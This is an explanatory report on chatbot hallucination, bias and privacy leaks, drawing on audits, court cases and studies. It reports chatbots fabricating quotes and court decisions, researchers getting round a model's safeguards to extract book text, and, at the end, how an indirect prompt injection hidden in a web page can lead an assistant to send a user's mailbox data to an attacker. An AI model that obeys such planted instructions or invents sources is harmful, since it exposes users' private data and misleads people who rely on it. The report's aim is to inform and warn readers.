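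Blake (2026) reports in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra cut factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7% on the company's internal tests. One answer in six still failed when the model did little step-by-step working. The test questions were presumably hard, since an error rate above 50% would be very surprising in everyday use, so the improvement is more informative than either figure. Blake also reports a study by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which web search and longer step-by-step working together reduced the hallucination rate to 8.6%.

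Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time it is asked. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best score was 92.4%, for a competitor's model. Even that model got about one easy question in thirteen wrong at least once. This standard is demanding. Rojas gives the example of asking a chatbot the same sum a hundred times. If it were right 99% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would have only about a 37% chance of getting all hundred right, although a user who asked once would hardly ever notice a problem.

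The Russian journalist Gubailovsky reports in *AI models no longer make up references, but flatter more and more* that Stanford researchers found the newest models almost never make up references. They also found that nearly half of the known weaknesses they looked at had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them.

A claim that a chatbot "hallucinates 5% of the time" means very little unless the reader knows which questions the testers asked, whether the model could search for information, and how the testers counted "I don't know". No published figure gives the chance that a particular answer about someone's medicines is wrong.

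### The news audit

The EBU audit comes closer to ordinary use. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, the same 30 questions. The questions came from real audiences, and each included a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster.

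They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but this is not a hallucination rate because it includes sourcing problems. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, including those that gave no source at all. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. The distinction matters when comparing products. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, by far the highest rate, but almost all of the gap came from sourcing. All four products had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

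The 20% includes outdated facts and misread sources as well as inventions. The clearest inventions were quotations. Of 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote, 12% had a significant problem with the quote. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave two quotes that the journalists could not find anywhere and reworded a third from a union leader.

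Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of the chatbots' answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Problems were most common in answers about stories that changed quickly, had complicated timelines, or required separating opinion from fact. The chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. One would expect so few refusals if training rewards guessing, though the audit can't show that this was the cause.

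The BBC's own results suggest that answers have improved. Between December 2024 and the 2025 audit, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because these figures come from only 362 and 237 answers, and the BBC used mostly paid versions the first time.

The audit as a whole warrants caution because the journalists were judging products that compete with their employers for readers, and "significant" is a subjective label. The request to use one broadcaster's material also made good sourcing harder than for a normal question. These limitations do not explain the error about the dead Pope or the made-up quotes.

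The audit's bigger limitation now is its age, because companies have replaced the models several times. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) shows that the 2025 figures still accompanied the EBU's calls for regulation in July 2026. By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's international survey were using chatbots for news, up from about 7% a year earlier. The audit is good evidence of the kinds of mistakes chatbots make with news, but a poor estimate of how often they make them in late 2026.

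### The court filings

Courts are one of the few places where people check AI output line by line and publish what they find. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (detailed in Charlotin's database), lawyers submitted a filing that cited at least six nonexistent decisions, with quotations. ChatGPT had invented the decisions, and one lawyer asked it whether they were real. When the other side objected, the lawyers handed in copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, more for standing by the decisions after others had questioned them than for the original mistake.

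In 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a database of court cases involving hallucinated material. It mainly includes decisions where the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus a few allegations that Charlotin judged worth including. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the legal technology firm Vaquill. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 by late November. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) says that most cases involve people who represent themselves, and that they often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer.

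A running total can only go up, so a new record doesn't show whether the problem is growing. Robert's quarterly counts for 2026 have fallen, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. That fits the Stanford finding about references, but the fall is probably smaller than it looks because cases reach the database late. The database gained 150 entries between 10 October and Robert's article, but only 117 cases dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were older cases. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise as more cases are added.

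Nobody can turn the total of 2,334 cases into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. If it were one million, the rate would be about 0.2%, and if it were ten million, about 0.02%. The count also depends on where people look. Charlotin has found most of the cases in the United States, partly because its court records are easier to access. In Britain, the barrister Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* had listed 100 confirmed and suspected cases by the end of October.

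Charlotin told Robert that, all things considered, there are not that many cases. That may well be right for invented precedents in court, but these are unusually easy to catch because the opposing lawyer can look them up and has every reason to. Hicks points out that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that subtly hurt the client, which are harder to find by searching court records. People who ask about a medicine or a tax deadline at home have no opposing lawyer to check the answer.

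### Fluency and detail

The most important thing for non-expert users to learn about hallucination should be that fluent, detailed answers are not more likely to be true. Blanchard and colleagues point out that correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. Even a reply that corrects the user can be wrong. When two broadcasters asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, the answer was that no such thing had happened and that the user might be thinking of science fiction. Two astronauts had in fact just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

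People often take precise details as a sign that somebody looked them up. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, and they placed the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. Carnegie Mellon was correct, but all the titles and years were wrong. Any one of these answers, seen alone, would have looked as if it came from a reliable record.

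Extra detail gives an answer more chances to be wrong. If an answer contains ten facts and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. So when a chatbot says that two little-known medicines are safe together, and adds a dose, an enzyme and the name of a clinical trial, those details are no reason to believe it. They are useful mainly because a pharmacist can check them.

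## Bias and unequal treatment

Bias is a systematic difference in how a chatbot treats or portrays people or groups. It can exist even when no single answer is false. For example, a chatbot might tell men to ask for a salary of $105,000 and equally qualified women to ask for $100,000. Both figures may be reasonable for the job, so checking either answer alone would not reveal the bias.

A chatbot is biased if, for example, women get false answers more often than men do. If it gives everyone a false answer one time in a hundred, it is unreliable but not biased. Political slant is a separate problem, because a chatbot that favours one party's view of taxes may give the same slanted answer to everybody, whatever their name or dialect.

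### Jobs, stereotypes and dialects

Bias can affect who gets a job interview, a scan or good advice. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model's salary recommendations for candidates with identical qualifications differed by up to 5% between groups.

A demeaning or stereotyped portrayal can do harm even when no decision is based on it. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, asked models to invent names for workers in India. The models rarely gave women's names to orthopaedic surgeons but gave them to most obstetricians and gynaecologists. They also used surnames from disadvantaged castes and tribes less often than other surnames. These patterns are hard to judge without real-world figures for comparison, because most orthopaedic surgeons are men and these castes and tribes are a minority of India's population.

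Chatbots can also work less well in some languages and dialects, as Weidinger and colleagues warned about Javanese. A Javanese speaker who gets more wrong answers than an English speaker has a worse product, even if the chatbot never mentions Javanese people.

### Where the differences come from

The first source of bias is the training text. A model learns to predict what people wrote, including their distortions. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that they showed women as younger than men across occupations, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women at work. The paper found the same pattern in GPT-2 Large, an old OpenAI model trained on internet text. The more strongly the model linked a role such as "intern" or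 "chairman of the board" with men, the more strongly it linked that role with older people. The correlation was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Human ratings can add to the problem. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models, the programs that score answers as human raters would. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to rewrite them all in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. On average, the reward models picked the better answer about 4 percentage points less often in the rewritten version. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a PIN, but it did the reverse when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

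All 17 also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English than to the rewritten ones. The results were mixed for texts that people had written themselves, so clumsy rewriting may explain part of that preference. Any real preference matters because developers use these scores to train chatbots.

A model also needs some cue about who people are to treat them differently, and users supply such cues without meaning to. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an OpenAI paper, points out that ChatGPT's memory feature can store a user's name and that another chatbot, Pi, asks for it. Dialect and earlier questions are also cues.

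*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared several cues that a user is Black or White: a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement. The study used 14.8 million prompts that asked three models for advice on health, salaries and the law. The type of cue affected the responses more than the user's group did. Responses to Black and White users were very similar when the cue was of the same type (a correlation of about 0.98), and less similar when different cues signalled the same group (about 0.66). The models seem to react to particular words more than to a fixed idea of who the user is.

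### The paired test

Researchers usually look for bias by asking the same question twice and changing only a cue to the person's identity, such as a name. This method predates chatbots. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a study published in 2004 in which two economists sent made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

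As a hypothetical example, a researcher writes 1,000 descriptions of symptoms and gives each to a chatbot under two names, A and B. The chatbot recommends urgent care 620 times for A and 560 times for B. That is 62% against 56%, a gap of 6 percentage points. The pairs might break down like this:

| | Urgent care for B | No urgent care for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent care for A | 530 | 90 | 620 |
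| No urgent care for A | 30 | 350 | 380 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

In 880 of the 1,000 pairs, the name makes no difference to the recommendation, so the evidence comes from the other 120. Chatbots' answers vary anyway, so some pairs would differ even if the name didn't matter, but those differences should split about 60 to 60. A split as uneven as 90 to 30 would happen by chance less than once in a million tries. With only 50 pairs, the same gap would be three recommendations, which nobody could tell from luck.

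No single user could see this gap, because each gets only one answer. The test also can't show which version is right without a medical standard to judge both against. If B's recommendations match what doctors would advise, the chatbot is sending too many people called A to urgent care, but if A's match, it is missing people called B who need treatment.

### Medical recommendations

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested nine models on 500 emergency cases. They presented each case without a social label and then with 23 different ones, such as "Black", "transgender woman", "high-income" or "unhoused". Each time, the models answered questions about urgency, further tests, treatment and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. The team expanded the test to 1,000 cases and 32 backgrounds for the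 version published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

In the smaller version, the labels changed urgency only slightly. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average difference from the unlabelled patient was between 0.7 and 2.3 points, depending on the model. For mental health assessments, the difference was between 2.2 and 25 points. In one case, a 45-year-old had lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the notes described this patient as gay, bisexual or transgender, but not when they left out sexuality and gender identity. Two physicians who reviewed such cases saw no clinical reason for the assessment. The word "heterosexual" had the same effect in the back pain case, so some models may partly have been reacting to any mention of sexuality.

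Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) describes a study in which models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. The models also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, while they often recommended only basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients.

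Bias can persist in newer models. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, tested GPT-5 on 500 cases. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, compared with 41–73% of cases for similar groups with the older GPT-4o. The direction of bias can also depend on the model and the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen suggested lower pain medication needs for women, while Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave ethnic minorities out of invented teaching cases.

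These tests put the label in a clinical note, where it is more conspicuous than the cues most people give when they ask about back pain. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a product for patients that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They collected 960 answers and found no significant effect of race or sex. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients.

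That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the data are consistent with a true gap anywhere from about 8 points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. The test could easily have missed the 6-point gap in the example above. In one diabetic emergency, the advice was not urgent enough in four of eight answers for Black patients and one of eight for White patients. But with so few answers, a difference at least that large would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

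### Résumés and hiring

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether the age pattern they had found online affected a chatbot's work. They had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The applicants in the women's résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than those in the men's and had 0.92 years less experience. A woman who asks a chatbot to draft her résumé would probably notice an invented job, but she is less likely to notice that a man's draft would have made him sound more senior.

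The researchers then asked the model to score the résumés out of 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and each extra year of age added roughly 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, or just over one point across 30 years. This difference is small, but it could matter if a recruiter reads only the top of a ranked list. Among young applicants, however, women scored higher than men.

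Newer evidence on hiring shows that the direction of bias can change. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White, and the model had to decide whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap.

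Results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models in that test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

This is good evidence that recent models don't simply copy employers' old preferences for White and male applicants, though it is weaker evidence about why. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training shifted the models, but they did not test this, and GPT-3.5 was their only model from 2023. They also asked the models for a one-word decision based on a short profile, so the results may not apply when a recruiter asks a chatbot to discuss several candidates.

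### Dialect since 2024

The results for dialect are less encouraging than those for names. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder cases, they also chose the death penalty more often for defendants who spoke it. Training on human feedback had reduced the models' openly racist associations but not the hidden ones.

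Two years later, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that the hidden bias persisted in Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. They asked the models to rate 2,019 tweets in African American English, and standard English versions with the same meaning, on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models generally gave the standard versions better ratings. The gaps were mostly small to moderate when a model rated one tweet at a time, and larger when it rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the gaps grew by about half on average. This matters for hiring because a recruiter may well ask a model to compare candidates.

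Kondapally and colleagues' findings on open bias also differ from the earlier study's. In side-by-side comparisons, telling the model which dialect each tweet was in made the gap larger for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The 2024 conclusion that training had at least dealt with open prejudice therefore looks too optimistic. The largest gaps were on traits close to language itself, such as how articulate or sophisticated a tweet was, and there was almost no gap on determination. Some of the effect may therefore be a judgement about informal grammar, but an applicant could still lose a job because of it.

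All three models date from 2024, so we can't infer from them how the best models of late 2026 behave. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models, including the more recent GPT-5.2. Names made little or no difference to the average answers for Black and White users, but dialect and plain statements of identity often did. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. A model can therefore pass a test that uses names and still treat people differently because of how they write.

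### When a different answer is right

Equal treatment does not always mean giving the same answer. If someone who is 30 weeks pregnant asks about ibuprofen, a chatbot should say that it can harm the baby. Leaving this out to treat everyone alike would be dangerous. For this reason, Tonneau and colleagues used only questions whose correct answer did not depend on the user's race or gender.

The medical difference also has to be real. *Same child, different risk*, a paper on childhood obesity, cites earlier research in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about race and medicine. An answer based on such a claim is both biased and false, so looking up the claim could at least expose the mistake.

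Unequal treatment is harder to deal with when it is based on accurate statistics. When GPT-4o recommended mental health assessments, its stated reason was often that LGBTQIA+ and homeless patients are more vulnerable to mental health problems. Omar and colleagues accept that depression may be more common in these groups. But suppose 20% of one group and 10% of another have depression, and a model recommends an assessment for anyone whose group has a rate above 15%. It will refer everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Of every 100 people it refers, 80 will not have depression, and it will miss the 10 in every 100 people in the second group who do.

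The statistic is correct, but the model has ignored the other information in the patient's case, including the heavy box. A doctor who wanted to catch more depression could ask all patients about it, whether or not their notes mention sexuality. A similar problem arises with salaries. If women in a job earn less than men on average, a model may correctly predict that a woman will be offered less. But if she asked what salary to request and the model gave her that lower figure, it could help to keep her pay low.

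Developers can also overcorrect. If two applications are identical apart from the name, there is no good reason to prefer either. Gao and colleagues argue that favouring Black or female applicants is unequal treatment, just as the older bias was. Some people would defend a preference for groups that employers have treated unfairly, but it would be strange for the size of that preference to depend on which model an employer uses. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3 points, while a larger Llama model released four months later showed no clear gap.

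### Why users can't see it

Users are usually advised to check a chatbot's answers. They can catch false statements this way, for example by asking a pharmacist or looking up a court record, but not unequal treatment, because the answers given to two groups may both be acceptable. In half of the cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues used, doctors considered two neighbouring levels of urgency reasonable. In some of these cases, a chatbot could always send one group to the emergency department and tell the other to see a doctor within 48 hours, and a doctor who reviewed any single answer would approve it.

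A user who suspects bias could ask again under a different name. In the example with 1,000 pairs, this would show no difference 88% of the time and a difference in the opposite direction 3% of the time. The user would probably be reassured, even though one comparison is far too small a test to reveal bias. The chatbot's memory might also still contain the user's real name.

Asking a chatbot whether it is biased is not a reliable way to find out. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* describes research in which GPT-4 refused to endorse the statement that "women are bad at managing people" but still preferred men's names when choosing someone to lead a management workshop. When Omar and colleagues challenged GPT-4o on 40 mental health recommendations it had made only for labelled patients, it withdrew 24 and defended the other 16, citing symptoms, stress or the emergency setting. The researchers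 knew which ones to challenge because they had seen the answers for the unlabelled patients.

Users can leave out personal details that don't affect the answer they need. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary of the Omar study, warns patients that demographic details may influence the care an AI system suggests. Someone with a sore back has little reason to mention their income or sexuality. But people who apply this advice too broadly may leave out their age or a pregnancy, both of which affect whether ibuprofen is safe for them. People who write in African American English can't hide their dialect without changing how they write, so following the advice takes the most work for people the bias already harms.

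Job applicants may never see the software that screens them. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose software screens job applications, must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. To show a pattern of discrimination, a rejected applicant would need records of how the software treated many people, but they see only their own rejection.

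A developer can run paired tests on its own chatbot and publish the results, but the results depend on which cues it chooses to vary. A developer that varied only names could truthfully report no gap between Black and White users even if people who write in African American English still got different advice.

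## Leaks of private information

Private information can leak through a chatbot in four ways, and a precaution against one may not protect against the others. A model can repeat personal details from its training text. The company that runs the chatbot can store conversations, have people read them and train new models on them. A model can infer personal details that users never mentioned. Finally, outsiders can obtain a conversation through a shared link, tracking software or an assistant with access to the user's accounts.

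Users can easily mistake where a chatbot got their personal information. If a chatbot mentions the town where a user lives, the user may think that the model memorised their address from the internet. That is possible, but there are more ordinary explanations. The user may have named the town in an earlier conversation, and a memory feature saved it. The company may have estimated the location from the internet connection, which Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes as Gemini's default. Or the model may have guessed.

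### Repeating the training text

A model can learn some passages so well that it reproduces them, which researchers call memorisation. The digits of a phone number follow hardly any pattern, so a model can learn to predict them only by adjusting its parameters to fit that one number. If the number appears once among trillions of tokens, the adjustment is tiny and later text may undo it, but if it appears on hundreds of pages, training pushes the parameters in the same direction hundreds of times.

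Small increases in the probability of each token can greatly increase the chance that a model produces a whole sequence. As a simplified example, suppose each digit of a ten-digit number is one token. If the model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.5, the chance that it produces the whole number is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If repetition raises each digit's probability to 0.9, the chance rises to 0.9¹⁰, or about 1 in 3.

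*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises studies which found that memorisation consistently increases with the size of the model and with how often a text is repeated in the training data. Someone whose address appears on one old web page should therefore be at less risk than someone whose address dozens of directory sites have copied. Some risk remains, because early work, including a 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues, recovered hundreds of exact passages from language models, some of them rare and sensitive. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues also got ChatGPT to reproduce training text, though companies have long since replaced the models used in these studies.

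The best recent evidence on commercial models comes from books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models in August and September 2025. After getting round Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% of it without the researchers having to get round any safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, after producing 4.0% of the book. Most of their tests on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text.

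These results show that safeguards on commercial models do not reliably stop them from reproducing memorised text. They are weak evidence of how often a model would reveal a private person's address, because copies of Harry Potter are far more common online than most people's addresses.

Some apparent leaks have nothing to do with training. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that capable models will copy whatever is in the prompt, whether or not they have seen it before. If a user pastes in a contact list and the chatbot repeats a number from it, the chatbot is copying the number from the list rather than recalling it from training.

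Anyone who uses a model could come across personal information it has memorised, including information about people who have never used a chatbot. The people concerned can do very little about it. Developers can train models not to repeat personal data, and Anthropic says it does. Under EU and some other privacy laws, people may have the right to object to Google's use of their data or to ask Google to correct false statements about them in Gemini's answers. Meta has a form for reporting answers that contain someone's personal information, but PolitiFact, a US fact-checking outlet, corrected a viral post that presented the form as a way to opt out of training. Taking down the original web page may keep the details out of future models, but it does not change models already trained.

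### What the company keeps

A message to a chatbot goes to the company's servers, which usually save it so that the user can return to the conversation. Software may flag the message as a possible breach of the company's rules. Employees or contractors read some conversations to check the quality of the answers or to investigate abuse. If the settings allow, the company can also use the conversation to train later models, which could then memorise parts of it.

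*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence was thinnest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention the subject, so the finding relied on a notice in the chatbot. Four companies also appeared to train on children's chats. Google did so only if the teenager opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI allowed accounts from the age of 13 and did not mention treating those users' chats differently, so their training on these chats is an inference.

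A user would have struggled to find all this out. Privacy policies are long and hard to read, and few people read them. King and colleagues also found that the main policy often left out important practices, which the companies described in separate notices and help pages. For OpenAI alone, they had to read six documents. Even a careful reader learns only what a company says it may do, and its actual practices can go further or not as far.

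Policies also change often. The table gives the main settings for personal accounts in late 2026, based on the companies' own pages, including OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

| Chatbot | Training on chats | How long the company keeps chats | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On by default. Opting out covers new chats only | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Chats that OpenAI has already separated from the account, or must keep for security or legal reasons |
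| Claude (Anthropic) | Depends on a setting that users see when they sign up | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Up to 5 years without identifying details if training is on, and up to 2 years if software flags a breach of the rules |
| Gemini (Google) | On while the "Keep activity" setting is on | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with the setting off | Up to 3 years for chats that people have reviewed, even if the user deletes them |
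| Copilot (Microsoft) | Users can opt out, for future chats only | 18 months | The opt-out does not cover advertising, security or other product improvements |

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* describes the change to Claude's training setting as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables it. Both descriptions are accurate if the setting is already on when users reach it, and many people will leave it on.

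Turning off training does not stop people from reading chats. Google still uses human reviewers for safety when "Keep activity" is off, and authorised OpenAI staff can open a chat to investigate abuse, provide support or deal with a legal matter. Anthropic may also use flagged conversations to train the models that enforce its rules, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

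Giving one of Claude's answers a thumbs up sends the entire conversation to Anthropic, which can store it for up to five years. Users may not expect one click to share everything they wrote, including private details such as a description of an illness.

Removing the account name from a chat does not make it anonymous, because the text may still identify the user. King and colleagues cite reporters who were told by contract workers reviewing chats for Meta that they regularly saw identifiable information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

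Meta also uses conversations for advertising. Since 16 December 2025, talking to its chatbot about hiking can lead to adverts for hiking boots on Facebook or Instagram (Meta, 2025). Meta says it does not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and some other sensitive topics for adverts, so a question about warfarin should not lead to any. Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to opt out was not to use Meta AI. Google says it does not use Gemini chats for advertising, and Microsoft lets Copilot users turn off personalised adverts.

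Temporary chats give users the most control over storage. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer them, and the companies do not use them to train their general models. The companies still keep a copy for a while, up to 30 days at OpenAI and 72 hours at Google. Business accounts usually have stricter terms, but since June 2026 Anthropic has kept all prompts to its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform that offers those models.

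### What a model can work out

Someone who asks about warfarin probably has a heart or clotting problem, even if they do not mention one. If they add that their grandchildren are visiting and the trams have stopped for carnival, an attentive reader could also narrow down their age and city. A model can make the same inferences because its training text links such details to illnesses, ages and places.

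*Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested how well nine models could infer eight personal attributes, including location and age, from texts that real people had written. The models were right about 85% of the time with their first guess and about 95% of the time with three guesses. Even after software removed obvious personal details from the texts, the models could still infer many attributes. Newer models are probably better at this. The 85% figure applies only to the attributes and texts in the test, so it doesn't mean that a model can guess most facts about anyone.

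The company can make such inferences from a user's chats, and a stranger can make them from public posts. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that details also add up across conversations, so a user who was careful each time may still have revealed a lot. Wrong inferences can do harm too. A chatbot that wrongly concludes a user is pregnant might advise her against a medicine she could safely take.

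Gemini users can view and edit a summary of what the system has stored about them, and Copilot users can ask what information it has about them. These features help with stored facts but don't reveal everything the model could later infer from them. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes browser extensions that highlight personal details before the user sends a message. Such tools can presumably spot a name or phone number more easily than an indirect clue, such as a remark about trams.

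When users ask a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen, they can leave out personal details that don't affect the answer, such as remarks about trams or their grandchildren. Those who take warfarin need to mention it, because otherwise the chatbot may wrongly tell them that ibuprofen is fine.

### Shared links and trackers

When a user presses a chatbot's share button, the company typically puts a copy of the conversation on a web page that anyone with the link can read. If someone posts the link on a forum, a search engine may list the page in its results.

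Chatbot users' private information became public several times in 2025. In June, Meta AI users put conversations, audio clips and images on a public feed, seemingly by accident, according to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026). Almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations also became searchable on Google. OpenAI had offered an option labelled "Make this chat discoverable", and Cybersecurity News reports that many people who selected it seemed unaware of what it did. OpenAI removed the option that summer and called it a "short-lived experiment", according to Morris' *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (2025).

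Later in August, Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had listed more than 370,000 Grok chats, including medical and psychological questions. These figures are counts of conversations, and nobody knows how many strangers read them.

It happened again in July 2026, when Reddit users found a Google search that brought up shared Claude conversations. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reported at least 200. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys, according to Nolan's *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (2026). Anthropic replied that it does not give search engines lists of shared chats, and that users make a conversation public when they share it. That describes the feature fairly,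 but people who send a link to one colleague don't usually think of it as publishing, so the companies could have expected the misunderstanding, especially after 2025.

A user can copy the relevant answer into an email instead of sharing a link. ChatGPT users can also find and delete their old links in the app's data settings, though this does not remove copies that others have saved. Hiding a link from Google does not delete it, and many of the Claude links still worked after they had disappeared from the search results.

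InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's website that could have let an attacker read the private chats of anyone who opened a specially prepared link while logged in. Security researchers reported the flaw on 18 October 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by 26 October. The researchers had tested it only on their own accounts.

Users' information can also go to companies they can't see, because chatbot sites, like other websites, often include tracking software from advertising and analytics companies. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 chatbot sites and found that 21 sent conversation titles to such companies and nine sent users' exact prompts. Titles can reveal a lot because chatbots tend to write ones that summarize the subject, such as "Taking ibuprofen with warfarin". Many of the sites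 also sent users' email addresses, which can connect a title to a person.

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) found similar practices among nine prominent services. Some services also let anyone with a conversation's web address open it, so a tracker that received the address could read the whole conversation. Blocking trackers in the browser may prevent some of this, but opting out of training does not.

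### Assistants that read mail and web pages

Gemini can connect to a user's email, files and photos, and can browse websites and carry out tasks. Claude can connect to services such as Google Drive. Such assistants need access to private data to be useful, so anyone who can influence what they do may be able to obtain that data.

Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their mailbox to summarise a web page. The page's author has hidden an instruction in it that people can't see on the screen but the assistant can read. The instruction is to find something in the user's mailbox and send it to the author. The model receives the user's request and the page as one long text. Developers train models to follow only the user's instructions, but this does not always work. If the model treats the hidden instruction as part of its task, it uses its access to the mailbox to send the author the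 data. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An email or a shared document can carry the same kind of instruction.

The attack works only if the assistant can access private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities would prevent the attack but make the assistant less useful.

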